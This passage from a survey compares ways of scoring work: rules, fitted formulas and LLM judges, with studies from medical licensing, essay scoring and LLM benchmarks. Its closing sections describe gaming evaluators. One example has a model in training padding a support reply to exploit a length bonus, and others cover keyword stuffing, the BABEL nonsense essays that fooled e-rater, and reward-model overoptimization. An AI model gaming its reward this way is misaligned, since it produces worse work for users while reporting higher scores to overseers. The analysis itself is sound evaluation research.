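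Rules could magnify a small disagreement. In an invented case, two panels write rules for the earlier pneumonia patient. One caps the score at 3 unless the examinee orders a chest x-ray before hour 4, and the other sets the deadline at hour 6. An examinee who orders the x-ray at hour 5 and does everything else well gets a 3 under the first panel's rules and a 9 under the second's. If the panels had rated the same log directly, they might have given it a 6 and a 7, because doctors on both would have seen good care with a slightly late x-ray. Formulas fitted to hundreds of each panel's ratings would hardly differ.

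Developers could reduce this error by averaging the scores from several panels' rules, just as they average raters' scores. If scores from two panels' rules correlate at 0.6, the averages from two pairs of panels should correlate at 2 × 0.6 / (1 + 0.6), or 0.75. But using two panels instead of one doubles the work of writing rules, which already takes many hours for each case.

The evidence that rules are less stable is still weak, because the two studies used different panels and different statistics. A better test would have the same panels rate performances and state rules, and compare how much each method's scores depend on the panel.

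### Why the exam moved to rules

The exam nevertheless switched from regression to rules, as Margolis and Clauser (2020) describe in a history of its scoring. Closer agreement with doctors is very unlikely to have been the reason, since rules had at best matched regression on that measure.

The most likely reason is that doctors can check a rule. Clauser, Margolis and Clauser point out that regression weights may be a "black box" to the experts, who then can't confirm that the scoring matches their intentions. A doctor can say whether four hours is too long to wait for an x-ray, but not whether a weight of 1.5 should have been 1.3. A committee can also write rules before anyone has taken a case, whereas regression needs a sample of performances that doctors have already rated.

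Clauser, Margolis and Clauser suggest that a testing programme might use regression until its developers understand a task well enough to write rules for it. The medical exam used regression first and rules later.

Agreement with ratings leaves a lot undecided even when two methods do equally well. If two sets of scores each have a correlation of r with the same ratings, the lowest correlation they can have with each other is

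r² − (1 − r²) = 2r² − 1

If two evaluators each have a correlation of 0.8 with the same human ratings, the correlation between their own scores could be as low as 0.28. They could therefore match the ratings equally well and still pass and fail many different people. In practice their scores would usually be much closer than this minimum, but someone still has to decide which evaluator is right when they disagree about a person. For a medical licence, it matters that experts can decide this by looking at the reasons for a score.

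#### One scoring method for every patient

The same research group also asked whether each simulated patient needs its own scoring method. *Comparison of Automated Scoring Methods for a Computerized Performance Assessment* (Harik, Baldwin and Clauser, 2013) compares five strategies, all based on expert judgement. Some were specific to one case, and others were generic, applying to many. The paper appears to be the published version of the 2010 work in which rule-based scoring came to do as well as regression, so the two shouldn't count as separate evidence.

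Generic methods were workable and cheaper, but their scores matched those experts would give less closely. This drawback seems to be smaller for essays. In 2010, Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani compared generic and question-specific versions of e-rater and found only modest differences. This is probably because clear sentences and developed ideas improve an essay on almost any question, whereas whether urgently inserting a needle into the chest saves or injures someone depends on the patient.

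### Weights from ratings and weights from committees

Essays also allow a more controlled comparison that keeps the features the same and changes only the source of the weights. In *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, Ben-Simon and Bennett (2007) used essays from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), an American survey of what schoolchildren know. Each of 1,255 eighth-graders wrote one informative and one persuasive essay on a computer in 2002, and human raters scored each essay from 1 to 6. The researchers built the scoring models on 250 students' essays and tested them on the other 1,005 students' essays.

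They compared four versions of e-rater:

- An older version chose its own features from about 60 and fitted their weights to human scores.
- A newer version had 12 fixed features, chosen for their connection to good writing, and fitted the weights of 11 of them. This is the hybrid, since people chose the features and regression set most of the weights.
- Two further versions used the same 12 features, with weights set by committees of five writing experts. One committee saw the hybrid's weights before making its final choice (the informed committee), and the other did not (the independent committee).

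The experts first weighted five broad qualities without knowing how e-rater measured them. They then learned about the features and revised their weights. For the informative essay, the average weights in per cent were:

| Quality | Informed committee, at first | Independent committee, at first | Informed committee, final | Independent committee, final | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
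| Grammar, usage, mechanics and style | 13 | 16 | 25 | 23 | 43 |
| Organisation and development | 37 | 36 | 24 | 29 | 14 |
| Vocabulary suited to the question | 28 | 35 | 19 | 40 | 6 |
| Word complexity | 11 | 9 | 13 | 6 | 8 |
| Length | 11 | 4 | 19 | 2 | 30 |

The committees had met separately, but their weights at first differed by only 4 points on average. Both sets of weights differed from the hybrid's by about 20 points. By the end, the committees' weights differed by about 10 points, largely because the informed committee had moved towards the hybrid.

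The averages were close, but individuals disagreed a lot. Members of the independent committee gave organisation and development anything from 0 to 50 per cent, so another panel of five might have arrived at quite different weights. The hybrid's weights also didn't come entirely from human raters' scores. The 30 per cent for length was a default setting, so on length the experts were disagreeing with e-rater's developers as much as with the raters.

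#### The loss in agreement

Ben-Simon and Bennett then correlated each version's scores with the average of two human ratings, for the essays that had two. They also ran two checks that don't depend on those ratings alone. They correlated the scores for a student's two essays with each other, and they correlated the scores with the student's performance on different NAEP essays, which different people had marked.

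| Source of the scores | Two raters' average (informative / persuasive) | Student's two essays | Other NAEP essays (informative / persuasive) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older version, fitted features and weights | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.46 / 0.47 |
| Hybrid | 0.73 / 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.49 / 0.53 |
| Informed committee | 0.74 / 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.49 / 0.53 |
| Independent committee | 0.67 / 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.44 / 0.52 |
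| One human rater | – | 0.61 | 0.52 / 0.56 |

The informed committee's weights did not reduce the correlation with the human average. The independent committee's weights reduced it by 0.05 or 0.06 compared with the hybrid, which makes the typical error in predicting that average about 8% or 9% larger. That is a small loss for weights so different from the fitted ones, and it is consistent with Wainer's result about equal weights.

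The loss in exact agreement was larger. The independent committee's version gave the same score as the human raters 6 to 14 percentage points less often than the hybrid, and its scores were lower on average. The informed committee's version matched the raters 3 to 7 points less often than the hybrid, although its correlations were practically the same. Some of the gap with the hybrid may come from how each approach converted its results to the six-point scale. The two committees' versions used the same conversion, so only the weights can explain the differences between them.

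None of the versions came close to agreeing with the human raters as well as another human would. Two human raters correlated with each other at 0.78 on the informative essay and 0.87 on the persuasive one. By Uto's formula, an evaluator with as much error as one human rater should correlate with the average of two raters at about 0.83 and 0.90, respectively.

An expert could object that the raters were wrong and the committee right. NAEP's raters worked quickly and had to agree with one another, and Ben-Simon and Bennett suggest that such conditions draw attention to grammatical errors, which are quick to spot. The students' other NAEP essays offer a partial check on this by showing whether a score predicts how a student writes elsewhere. The independent committee's weights did no better than the hybrid's on this measure either. But raters marked those essays under similar conditions, so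 they could have paid the same attention to grammatical errors.

#### When the experts overruled their own weights

The study examined essays on which a committee's version and the human rater differed by 2 to 4 points. Each committee received 60 such essays for each question, with both scores but no indication of which was which. The experts picked the better score or gave their own.

The independent committee mostly sided with the human rater. Its members' average verdicts correlated with the rater's scores at 0.80 and 0.86 on the two questions, but with the scores e-rater produced from their own weights at only 0.28 and 0.36. The informed committee also favoured the human rater, but less strongly. On these essays, e-rater often gave scores that the experts rejected, even though it was applying their own stated policy. The researchers picked essays with large disagreements, so these figures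 don't show how accurate the weights were on ordinary essays.

The weights may not have been the problem. Content and organisation made up 69% to 76% of the reasons the experts gave for their verdicts, and the independent committee had given 69% of the weight to organisation and vocabulary, e-rater's nearest equivalents. But e-rater measured content by comparing an essay's words with those of essays people had already scored, so a student who merely restated the question could do well on this feature. The experts often complained of such essays when they preferred the human rater's lower score.

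A fitted weight therefore reflects both how much raters care about a quality and how well the program measures it. If a feature measures content badly, it predicts the ratings badly, and regression gives it a low weight even if content matters most to the raters. But a committee that weights qualities by importance can give a high weight to a feature that measures its quality badly. Some of the experts noticed this problem and gave more weight to features they found less objectionable, so even their final weights didn't depend only on what they thought makes good writing.

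The stated weight on length was also a poor guide to its effect on scores. The informed committee gave length 19% of the weight and the hybrid gave it 30%, yet the committee's scores correlated more strongly with the number of words (0.87 compared with 0.81 on the informative essay). Two of the features for organisation were the number of parts in the essay and the average number of words in each part. Multiplying the two gives roughly the essay's length, so when the committee raised the weight on organisation, it also raised the influence of length.

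Ben-Simon and Bennett suggest starting with fitted weights and letting experts adjust them moderately. That's sensible when the features are crude, though the experts may defer to the fitted numbers. With better features, such as a language model's answers to specific questions about content, there would be less reason to start from the fitted weights.

#### Essays on new questions

The committees' weights might work better than fitted weights on questions not used for fitting, if they reflected something general about good writing. The researchers tested this on four other NAEP questions, with about 200 essays for each. They kept all the weights but used 100 extra essays per question to set up the vocabulary features. The table gives the correlations with one human rating.

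| Essays | Hybrid | Informed committee | Independent committee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Informative, original question | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Informative, new question A | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Informative, new question B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Persuasive, original question | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Persuasive, new question A | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Persuasive, new question B | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

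The hybrid's weights did at least as well as either committee's on every new question, and the independent committee's disadvantage grew on the informative ones. But the new essays came from the same survey and age group, and raters used the same kind of rubric. The test shows that fitted weights can carry over to a new question within one testing programme, but it provides little evidence about other kinds of writing.

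### Language models with and without labels

Language models remove the need to build features by hand. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025) at the Educational Testing Service say this is part of the models' appeal for testing organisations, and think they might also outperform the older methods. The researchers propose separate practices for collecting evidence that language models' scores are valid. Developers still have to choose between a stated policy and people's labels, because they can give a language model instructions, train it on labelled work, or do both.

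In the AutoMetrics experiments, prompted judges usually did better than a small model fine-tuned on the ratings. But the judges were also much more capable models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the standard came from.

Mukherjee and Sitaram's experiment better isolates the effect of the source, because they tested the same judges before and after training on human labels. Training clearly helped on safety but not on JudgeBench, where a response's length did not indicate whether it was right.

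One explanation is that a judge can learn from labels which answers people want, but not the knowledge it needs to tell whether an answer is correct. What counts as unsafe depends partly on policy, and a few hundred examples can convey much of that policy. If this explanation is right, stating the policy should also help, provided experts can state it, and Forum AI's test on news sources suggests that it does.

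Training on labels has the clearest advantage where people can recognise good work but can't explain what makes it good clearly enough for a judge to follow. Even then, it may not help, since full fine-tuning on thousands of labels made one of Mukherjee and Sitaram's judges less accurate.

### How the ranking changes

When there are few labels, it helps if the evaluator has little to learn from them. Ben-Simon and Bennett's hybrid had to learn only 11 weights from 250 students' essays, and it outperformed the version that also had to select its features from 60. AutoMetrics benefited from choosing among ready-made evaluators, but it chose badly when the sample was very small. A large model has to learn far more from each label, unless it already has most of the relevant abilities, as Mukherjee and Sitaram's judges did.

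The ranking also depends on how well experts can state their policy, which can change without any new labels. The rules for simulated patients seem to have improved this way, so when a comparison finds rules inferior, the reason may be that the experts were poorly interviewed. The essay committees had a different problem, which was that their members agreed on average about what matters in writing but the program couldn't measure it.

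In principle, fitted standards are less likely than stated ones to carry over to new work, because a rule such as a 100-word limit applies to any support reply. In practice, it depends on what the fitting procedure learned. The 11 weights for essays worked on new questions because raters seem to have looked for much the same things in each, but Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes did much worse on a benchmark other than the one they were fitted to. RED outperformed BLEU, but none of its trees was tested on an unfamiliar translation system, so the result doesn't show whether RED would carry over to one.

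## What agreement with human raters shows and what it hides

Most of the comparisons so far measure success by agreement with human raters, but the same evaluator can agree closely on one measure and poorly on another.

### Single items and whole systems

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OCTAVE*, had 11 combinations of language model and coding tool build browser games from written descriptions. Each game had ten requirements, for example that enemies can use a new route after the player destroys a wall. An LLM judge, GPT-6 Astra, read the source code and decided which requirements the game met. People then played 67 of the games and gave their own verdicts, which the researchers could compare with the judge's on 241 requirements:

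| | Judge: met | Judge: not met | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Player: met | 102 | 81 | 183 |
| Player: not met | 11 | 47 | 58 |
| Total | 113 | 128 | 241 |

The players marked 75.9% of the games' 241 requirements as met, while the judge marked 46.9%. They agreed on 149 requirements, or 61.8%. Chance agreement is (183 × 113 + 58 × 128) / 241², or 48.4%, so kappa is (0.618 − 0.484) / (1 − 0.484), or about 0.26.

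Yet the players and the judge ranked the systems in almost the same order. Spearman's correlation between the pass rates they gave was 0.95 across the eight combinations with at least 20 verdicts each.

Both results are possible because the judge was strict with every system. It passed 55.7% of the requirements that players considered met and 19.0% of those they considered unmet. If these two rates are the same for every system, then

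judge's pass rate = 0.190 + 0.367 × players' pass rate

A system with a 90% pass rate from players would get 52% from the judge, and one with 60% would get 41%. The judge would rank the two correctly but shrink the gap between them from 30 points to 11. Such a judge can be useful for ranking systems, but a developer shouldn't rely on it to find broken features, because players thought 63% of the requirements it marked as failed had been met. Its passes were more reliable, and players agreed with 90% of them.

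Even for ranking, 0.95 is weaker evidence than it looks. Each system had only 22 to 34 verdicts, and players gave six of the eight systems pass rates between 80% and 94%, so a few different verdicts could have changed the order. The sample also didn't cover the same requirements for every system. Claude Fable 5 came last of the eight with both the players and the judge, but third of 11 on the requirements stated in the descriptions when the judge scored all 180 games. Players might therefore disagree with the benchmark's full ranking, even though they and the judge ranked this sample similarly.

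A judge that ranks systems correctly can still get other comparisons wrong. Each game had six requirements that were stated in the description given to the model and four that were hidden. Players considered 85.4% of the stated requirements met but only 60.0% of the hidden ones, which suggests that models handle stated requirements better. The judge considered 47.0% of the stated requirements and 46.7% of the hidden ones met. Its pass rates for the two kinds were also nearly equal on the full benchmark, so someone relying on the judge alone could conclude that models handle both equally well.

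When the players disagreed with the judge, the players may have been wrong, because a player can miss a rare fault that is visible in the code. But if the judge concluded from the code that a game couldn't run, it marked every requirement as failed, so one mistake could produce ten wrong verdicts. Only one person assessed each game, so we can't compare the judge's agreement with the players to how often two people would agree.

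### The same judge on two scales

*RECITE* (Ro and Abbasi-Asl, 2026) tested how well language models revise the rules about who may join a clinical trial. An LLM judge, GPT-4o, compared each revision with the trial organisers' own. It scored the revision from 0 (no overlap) to 4 (fully equivalent) and gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether it was acceptable. The researchers compared these assessments with 200 ratings by ten experts. Quadratically weighted kappa was 0.694 for the scores, but kappa was only 0.292 for the verdicts.

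Ro and Abbasi-Asl explain that a yes-or-no verdict discards information about partial agreement. Suppose an expert gives eight revisions scores of 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4, and the judge gives the same revisions 0, 1, 3, 3, 2, 2, 4 and 4. Their scores never differ by more than a point, and weighted kappa is 0.86. But if a revision needs at least a 3 to be acceptable, the expert and the judge disagree on the middle four, and kappa for the yes-or-no verdicts is 0.

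The judge also seems to have been stricter when it gave yes-or-no verdicts than when it gave scores. It gave at least a 3, meaning "largely equivalent", to 75.3% of GPT-4o's revisions, but marked only about 20% as acceptable. Experts willing to accept a largely equivalent revision would often have disagreed with its verdicts. The kappa for these verdicts is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.286.

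Ro and Abbasi-Asl use the five-point score as their main measure because the judge agrees with experts more closely on it than on whether a revision is acceptable. But the choice of measure affects which model looks better. GPT-4o had a higher average score than Llama-3.1-70B (3.0 compared with 2.8), while the judge accepted about 38% of Llama's revisions and only 20% of GPT-4o's. Someone who plans to use a revision without rewriting it needs to know whether it's acceptable, even though that is harder to measure.

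Human raters show the same pattern. In one study that Bennett and Zhang review in Drasgow, two people scored GRE essays. For one of the test's two writing tasks, their kappa was 0.42 without weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights.

The choice of measure also influenced public opinion of essay scoring. After a 2012 contest between nine automated scoring systems, a press release announced that people and software had "achieved virtually identical levels of accuracy". Bennett and Zhang show that this claim depends on the measure. On the first essay question, the median system's exact agreement with the human score was 20 percentage points lower than the agreement between two people, but its weighted kappa was 0.06 higher. The comparison wasn't quite fair to either side, because for some questions the contest compared the software with a score that combined two people's ratings.

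### Matching a low ceiling

Two studies of LLM judges had very different human ceilings. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge on professional work such as engineering reports and financial spreadsheets. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested one on plans for analysing data from wearable devices.

| Study | Judge with an expert | Two experts with each other |
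| --- | --- | --- |
| Professional work | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| Health data plans | 82.4% | 82.2% |

The health judge reached its human ceiling and the other didn't, but the health judge probably made more mistakes. Suppose every criterion has a right answer and experts make independent errors. If each expert is right with probability a, two experts agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

For this to equal 0.822, a must be about 0.90, so even a perfect judge would have agreed with a health expert only about 90% of the time. The health judge's agreement with the experts implies that it was also right about 90% of the time. By the same calculation, the judge of professional work was right about 96% of the time and its experts 99.9%.

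The experts in *MKA* rarely disagreed because its criteria state the expected value, tolerance or property, which leaves little to interpret. The health rubric, by contrast, required judgments such as whether the choice of statistical test was reasonable. *MKA* also tested only the more heavily weighted criteria.

Even if experts agree with each other only weakly, an automated judge that matches their level of agreement is useful when the alternative is a single expert. In Heydari and colleagues' study, ten data scientists spent 47 hours rating 141 plans, and a judge as accurate as one of them could rate thousands more at little cost. But matching that level of agreement doesn't show that the ratings are accurate. Averaging several ratings or clarifying the criteria may improve the standard, but if the experts disagree about what good work is, someone has to decide which standard to apply.

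A judge that agrees closely with human raters can also err more often in one direction than the other. The judge in *MKA* passed 7.1% of the criteria that most experts marked as failed, and failed 2.1% of those that most experts marked as passed, so it was somewhat lenient with bad work. If a judge's error rates are the same for every model, a real difference of 10 points between two models would appear as about 9.1 points with this judge and 3.7 with the judge in *OCTAVE*.

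Agreement can also vary between kinds of work. The judge in *RubricsTree* had a kappa of 1.000 with health experts for questions about users' health data, but only 0.657 for explanations.

### When the test measures imitation

Heydari and colleagues developed their judge using experts' ratings of plans for 75 health questions and tested it on plans for 25 others. This is a fair test of whether the judge had learned the experts' standard, because the test plans were new. But the same group of experts supplied both sets of ratings. If they had all overlooked one kind of statistical error, the judge could have learned to miss it too and still done well on the test.

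Agreement with human raters can substantially overstate how well a model measures quality. Suppose 75% of the variation in ratings comes from quality and 25% from a preference for long answers that is unrelated to quality. A model that reproduces these ratings perfectly has a correlation of 1 with the raters, but only √0.75, or about 0.87, with quality. Testing the model on more ratings from the same raters wouldn't reveal the difference.

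An evaluator can also predict ratings without measuring what the raters care about. In a public version of the 2012 essay contest, glacier scientist Martin O'Leary used the number of punctuation marks as a feature, explaining that the number of commas was a very strong predictor of the human scores. The entry came sixth, with a weighted kappa of almost 0.80.

Bennett and Zhang want evidence about the human ratings before anyone uses them as a standard, since raters may agree closely only because they all look at features that are easy to see. Researchers can check whether raters follow the rubric, whether they handle unusual work correctly, and whether their scores correlate more with other measures of writing than with, say, typing speed.

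### From a score to a decision

Suppose an evaluator matches reliable human ratings perfectly. Its scores could still be a poor basis for admitting a student or licensing a doctor. The measurement theorist Michael Kane describes the case for using a score as a chain of four links, which Clauser, Margolis and Clauser apply to simulations in Drasgow:

- Scoring: the evaluator applied the intended standard to this performance.
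- Generalisation: the person would get a similar score on other tasks of the same kind, or from another equally qualified panel's standard.
- Extrapolation: the score indicates how the person performs outside the test.
- Decision: using the score has the intended consequences.

Agreement with raters supports only the first link, and the chain is only as strong as its weakest one. The studies of GRE essays that Bennett and Zhang collected show how much can be lost along the way:

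| Link | What the researchers compared | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scoring | Two raters' scores for the same essay | 0.74 to 0.78 |
| Generalisation | Scores for two essays by the same person | 0.51 to 0.62 |
| Extrapolation | Test scores and graded samples of the person's coursework | 0.38 |

These figures come from separate studies, and part of the decline reflects noise in the measures. But they are all based on human ratings, so a program that reproduced those ratings would have the same weaker links, and a better program couldn't fix them. Setting more essays would help with generalisation, and choosing tasks closer to real coursework might help with extrapolation.

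The medical licensing exam has a weakness that agreement with human raters can't reveal. Doctors' scores rise over the first few simulated patients of the day, although their medical skill can't have improved that quickly. They are probably getting used to the software. A human rater who reads the logs would see the same improvement and give the same rising scores.

In another part of that exam, actors played patients, and examinees got a point for each important piece of information they obtained. Many responded by memorising lists of questions and asking as many as they could, instead of working towards a diagnosis. A rater applying the same checklist would have agreed with their scores, so measuring agreement would not have revealed the problem. The exam's developers then dropped the checklist and scored the patient history that examinees wrote down afterwards.

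Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, ask for similar evidence. Besides agreement with human scores, they want developers to examine whether the scoring suits the test's purpose, how the scores relate to independent measures, whether they generalise across tasks and test forms, and how they affect the whole population and groups within it.

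### Thresholds and differences between groups

Testing organisations often set numerical thresholds for the statistical part of this evidence. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) describes common ones, several of which come from Williamson, Xi and Breyer:

| Check | Common threshold |
| --- | --- |
| Weighted kappa between automated and human scores | At least 0.70 |
| Drop from the agreement between two people | Less than 0.10 |
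| Difference between average automated and human scores, overall and within each group | Less than 0.10 or 0.15 standard deviations |

These thresholds are for tests of people, but they are a useful comparison for LLM judges. The judge in *RECITE* just misses the first on its five-point scale. The judge in *OCTAVE* falls far short of the third, because its average is about 0.68 standard deviations below the players'.

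ETS prefers to compare automated scores with true scores, which are free of individual raters' errors. It uses a measure called the proportional reduction in mean squared error:

PRMSE = 1 − (average squared error in predicting the true score) / (variance of true scores)

Above 0.95, developers can mostly use automated and human scores interchangeably. Below 0.70, evidence that the automated scores measure the intended skill is very limited. ETS doesn't treat either figure as a universal rule, and expects stronger evidence when the test has serious consequences or the automated score makes up a large part of the result.

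Researchers have to check groups separately because a large error for a small group hardly changes the overall figures. Suppose automated and human scores correlate at 0.80, and the program then starts scoring one group half a standard deviation too high. If the group makes up 5% of test takers and is otherwise typical, the overall correlation falls only to about 0.795 and the overall average rises by 0.025 standard deviations. Both changes would probably go unnoticed, although the error within the group is more than three times the looser threshold.

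A real case involves GRE and TOEFL test takers' essays from mainland China.

Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali found in 2012 that these test takers got higher scores from e-rater than from human raters. They suspected that the cause was preparation courses, which encourage students to memorise long passages and reproduce them in the test. E-rater would give a fluent memorised passage a high score, while a person may notice that it doesn't answer the question.

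Two human raters are much less likely to differ in this way. ETS points out that if a testing organisation assigns raters to essays at random, the difference between two raters' scores can be related to a test taker's background only by chance. The difference between a program's score and a person's can be systematic, so the program's disagreements may do more harm even if it disagrees with people no more often than they disagree with each other.

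The difference in averages is hard to check for small groups. With a correlation of 0.80 and equal spreads, its 95% confidence interval is about ±0.18 standard deviations for a group of 50, which is wider than either threshold, and about ±0.06 for a group of 500.

### Choosing a test for each source

Experts can read rules and look for faults in their logic before anyone uses them. Agreement with human ratings is also less circular for rules than for a fitted model, provided the people who wrote the rules didn't supply the ratings. But a rule can still reflect one committee's peculiar policy, and different panels can write considerably different rules, so a second panel should review the rules or write its own.

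In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) used a version of this test for written criteria. Their system turns instructors' solutions to business school cases into rubrics, which an LLM judge uses to grade answers. For some of the questions, three annotators wrote their own rubrics and graded the answers before seeing the automated rubric or scores. This tests the choice of criteria as well as the judge's use of them. If the annotators had started from the automated rubric, they might have overlooked whatever it left out.

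A small fitted model most needs testing on new data, because its questions or weights may depend on quirks of the sample used to fit it. Developers can keep the model fixed and see whether its agreement with human ratings falls. The minimum is a test on held-out work from the same collection. Harder tests use new groups of people or new tasks, such as the new essay questions on which Ben-Simon and Bennett tried their fitted weights.

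Testing a large model trained on ratings on new work isn't enough, because the model may have learned the original raters' habits. New raters help most if they don't share those habits. Experts with time to check each answer could reveal that the original raters had rewarded confidently stated mistakes, whereas another thousand people recruited the same way would probably make the same errors.

Where possible, developers should also compare the scores with an outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the work. The support team could check whether customers who followed a highly rated reply got their routers working, and how many of them unexpectedly lost their Wi-Fi passwords.

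## Training a system against its evaluator

An evaluator that agrees closely with people on ordinary work can agree with them much less once somebody tries to raise their score. Developers usually measure agreement on work that wasn't produced with that evaluator in mind. A student preparing for a test, or a model in training, will make whatever changes raise the score, and some of those changes won't improve the work.

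Suppose an evaluator's score for a support reply is the reply's true quality, from 0 to 10, plus a bonus of 1 point for every 100 words. Ordinary replies have a standard deviation of 2 points in quality but only 25 words in length, which is worth 0.25 points. If length and quality are unrelated, the score's correlation with quality is 2 / √(2² + 0.25²), or 0.99. Now a model in training tries several versions of the router reply:

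| Version | Words | Quality | Bonus | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 70 | 5 | 0.7 | 5.7 |
| Adds the missing warning | 100 | 8 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Also explains how routers work | 400 | 6 | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| Also repeats every step several times | 900 | 3 | 9.0 | 12.0 |

Adding the warning improves both the reply and its score. Lengthening the reply further makes it worse but keeps raising the score, so training favours the 900-word version. Even if the extra words did no harm, the score would agree less with quality. If length had a standard deviation of 300 words, the correlation between score and quality would be 2 / √(2² + 3²), or 0.55. It would fall even though the evaluator hasn't changed, because length would add more variation to the score than quality does.

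*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an LLM judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. In these terms, reward hacking is training that raises the bias while true quality stalls or falls.

### Meeting the letter of a rule

With written rules, the gap is between what the program checks and what the rule is meant to achieve. If the support team's program only searches for a word such as "warning", a reply that warns customers about something trivial will pass.

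Les Perelman, who taught writing at MIT and was a leading critic of automated essay scoring, gives a real example in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (2024), a reprint of his 2013 article on the 2012 essay-scoring contest. One question asked students to describe the obstacles to docking airships at the Empire State Building, and the markers had a list that included violent winds and flammable gas. Perelman had taken only one programming class, in 1967, but was fairly confident that he could write a program that scored these answers very well by counting key words and their synonyms.

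Such a program might well agree with the markers, because students who mention the winds usually explain why they mattered. If students knew the rule, they could list the terms without explaining anything, and the agreement would disappear.

Checkers for code have the same weakness. A model that earns full credit for an incomplete patch gets no further reward for finishing it, so a gap in the tests that rarely affects benchmark results can matter a great deal in training. Some rules have no such gap. For example, if the team wants short replies, a 100-word limit works equally well however hard a model is trained to meet it.

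### Essays written for the formula

A fitted formula gives weight to proxies such as length, which writers can increase without writing better. Perelman argued in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* that the link between length and score is largely a product of short tests on unfamiliar subjects. He compared essays from College Board research, a student's study and his own tests at MIT:

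| Time allowed | Variation in scores that length predicts | Equivalent correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 minutes | 40% to 60% | 0.63 to 0.77 |
| 1 hour | About 20% | 0.45 |
| 72 hours | 10% or less | 0.32 or less |

The essays came from different tests and students, so time may not be the only cause. Perelman also cites a study of untimed psychology essays in which length predicted only 1.7% of the variation in grades. But those essays had a 1,250-word limit, which lowers the correlation by making the lengths more alike. Still, the pattern is plausible and suggests that a formula fitted to 25-minute essays would give length too much weight in longer assignments.

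He also objected that some of e-rater's features were really measures of essay length. Attali and Powers, two ETS researchers, had found that a word count could replace its features for organisation and development.

#### Nonsense with high scores

In 2014 Perelman and three students built the BABEL Generator, a program that turns up to three key words into a long, grammatical-looking but meaningless essay. Its output includes the claim that "student is both inquisitive and tranquil". *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) reports the scores of 38 such essays on ETS's practice site for the GRE. All of them got at least 4 out of 6. Sixteen got a 6, and 14 of those had between 950 and 999 words. Perelman's web page, *BABEL Generator*, mentions another essay that the site gave a 0 as off topic or otherwise impossible to score.

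Zhang describes a 2001 experiment by ETS in which experts tried to fool an early version of e-rater. E-rater gave the top score to an essay that repeated several paragraphs 37 times, while human raters gave it the lowest score. ETS then fixed that fault.

ETS researchers responded to BABEL with a much larger test. In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) generated 106,239 BABEL essays and found that the 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. The 2016 version gave somewhat lower scores, mainly on three of the five writing tasks, but the researchers agreed that these were still much too high.

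They then fitted a random forest to e-rater's own features to detect BABEL essays. It made no mistakes on 41,260 new essays, about half of them written by students. It also flagged only 90 of 434,656 essays from real tests. Human raters had given 89 of those a score of 1 or judged them impossible to score, so the detector does almost no harm to real students.

Cahill and colleagues added that students are unlikely to write like BABEL in a test, and that in high-stakes tests human raters review essays that e-rater and a person score very differently. Perelman agreed that students couldn't use BABEL in an exam, so he called the detector a solution to a problem that didn't exist. He worried that students could pad their essays and memorise rare words, tactics the detector wouldn't catch.

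The evidence on those milder strategies is mixed. In a 2014 ETS study, replacing up to 5% of an essay's words with longer, rarer synonyms left 80% to 90% of scores unchanged. Perelman pointed out that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. E-rater's overscoring of GRE essays from mainland China, possibly due to memorised passages, is more worrying because it involves real test takers. On one of the two tasks, its scores averaged more than half a point above human raters' scores.

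BABEL shows that a meaningless essay could get a high score from e-rater, which ETS didn't dispute. It doesn't show how many students gained from this, and neither does the detector, which recognises one program's output rather than meaningless writing in general. Cahill and colleagues say it is common for someone to find a way to game the software and for the developers then to block it.

#### Aiming at the higher score

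Perelman also disputed the contest's evidence that software matched people on ordinary essays. For four of the eight questions, the organisers compared the software's scores with the higher of two human scores, but compared the two people's scores with each other. Suppose an essay deserves 3.4 and each person gives it a 3 or a 4. The higher score is a 4 in three of the four possible combinations. A program fitted to the higher score can learn to round up, but the human raters were not trying to match that score.

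The second reader and the software could be compared directly on one question, because both were measured against the first reader's score. The second reader matched that score exactly on 76% of essays for content and 73% for grammar and spelling, while the best programs matched it on 70% and 69%. Mark Shermis, who led the contest study, told Inside Higher Ed that others could use his work for further analysis.

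### The measured curve for reward models

Goodhart's law is often stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in reward models. They needed far more ratings than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train smaller reward models. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored its responses.

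They used either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the small reward model's score continued to rise. The gold score's gain R followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimised model's responses have moved from the original model's. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constant α describes the early gains and β the later losses, and both are fitted to the results.

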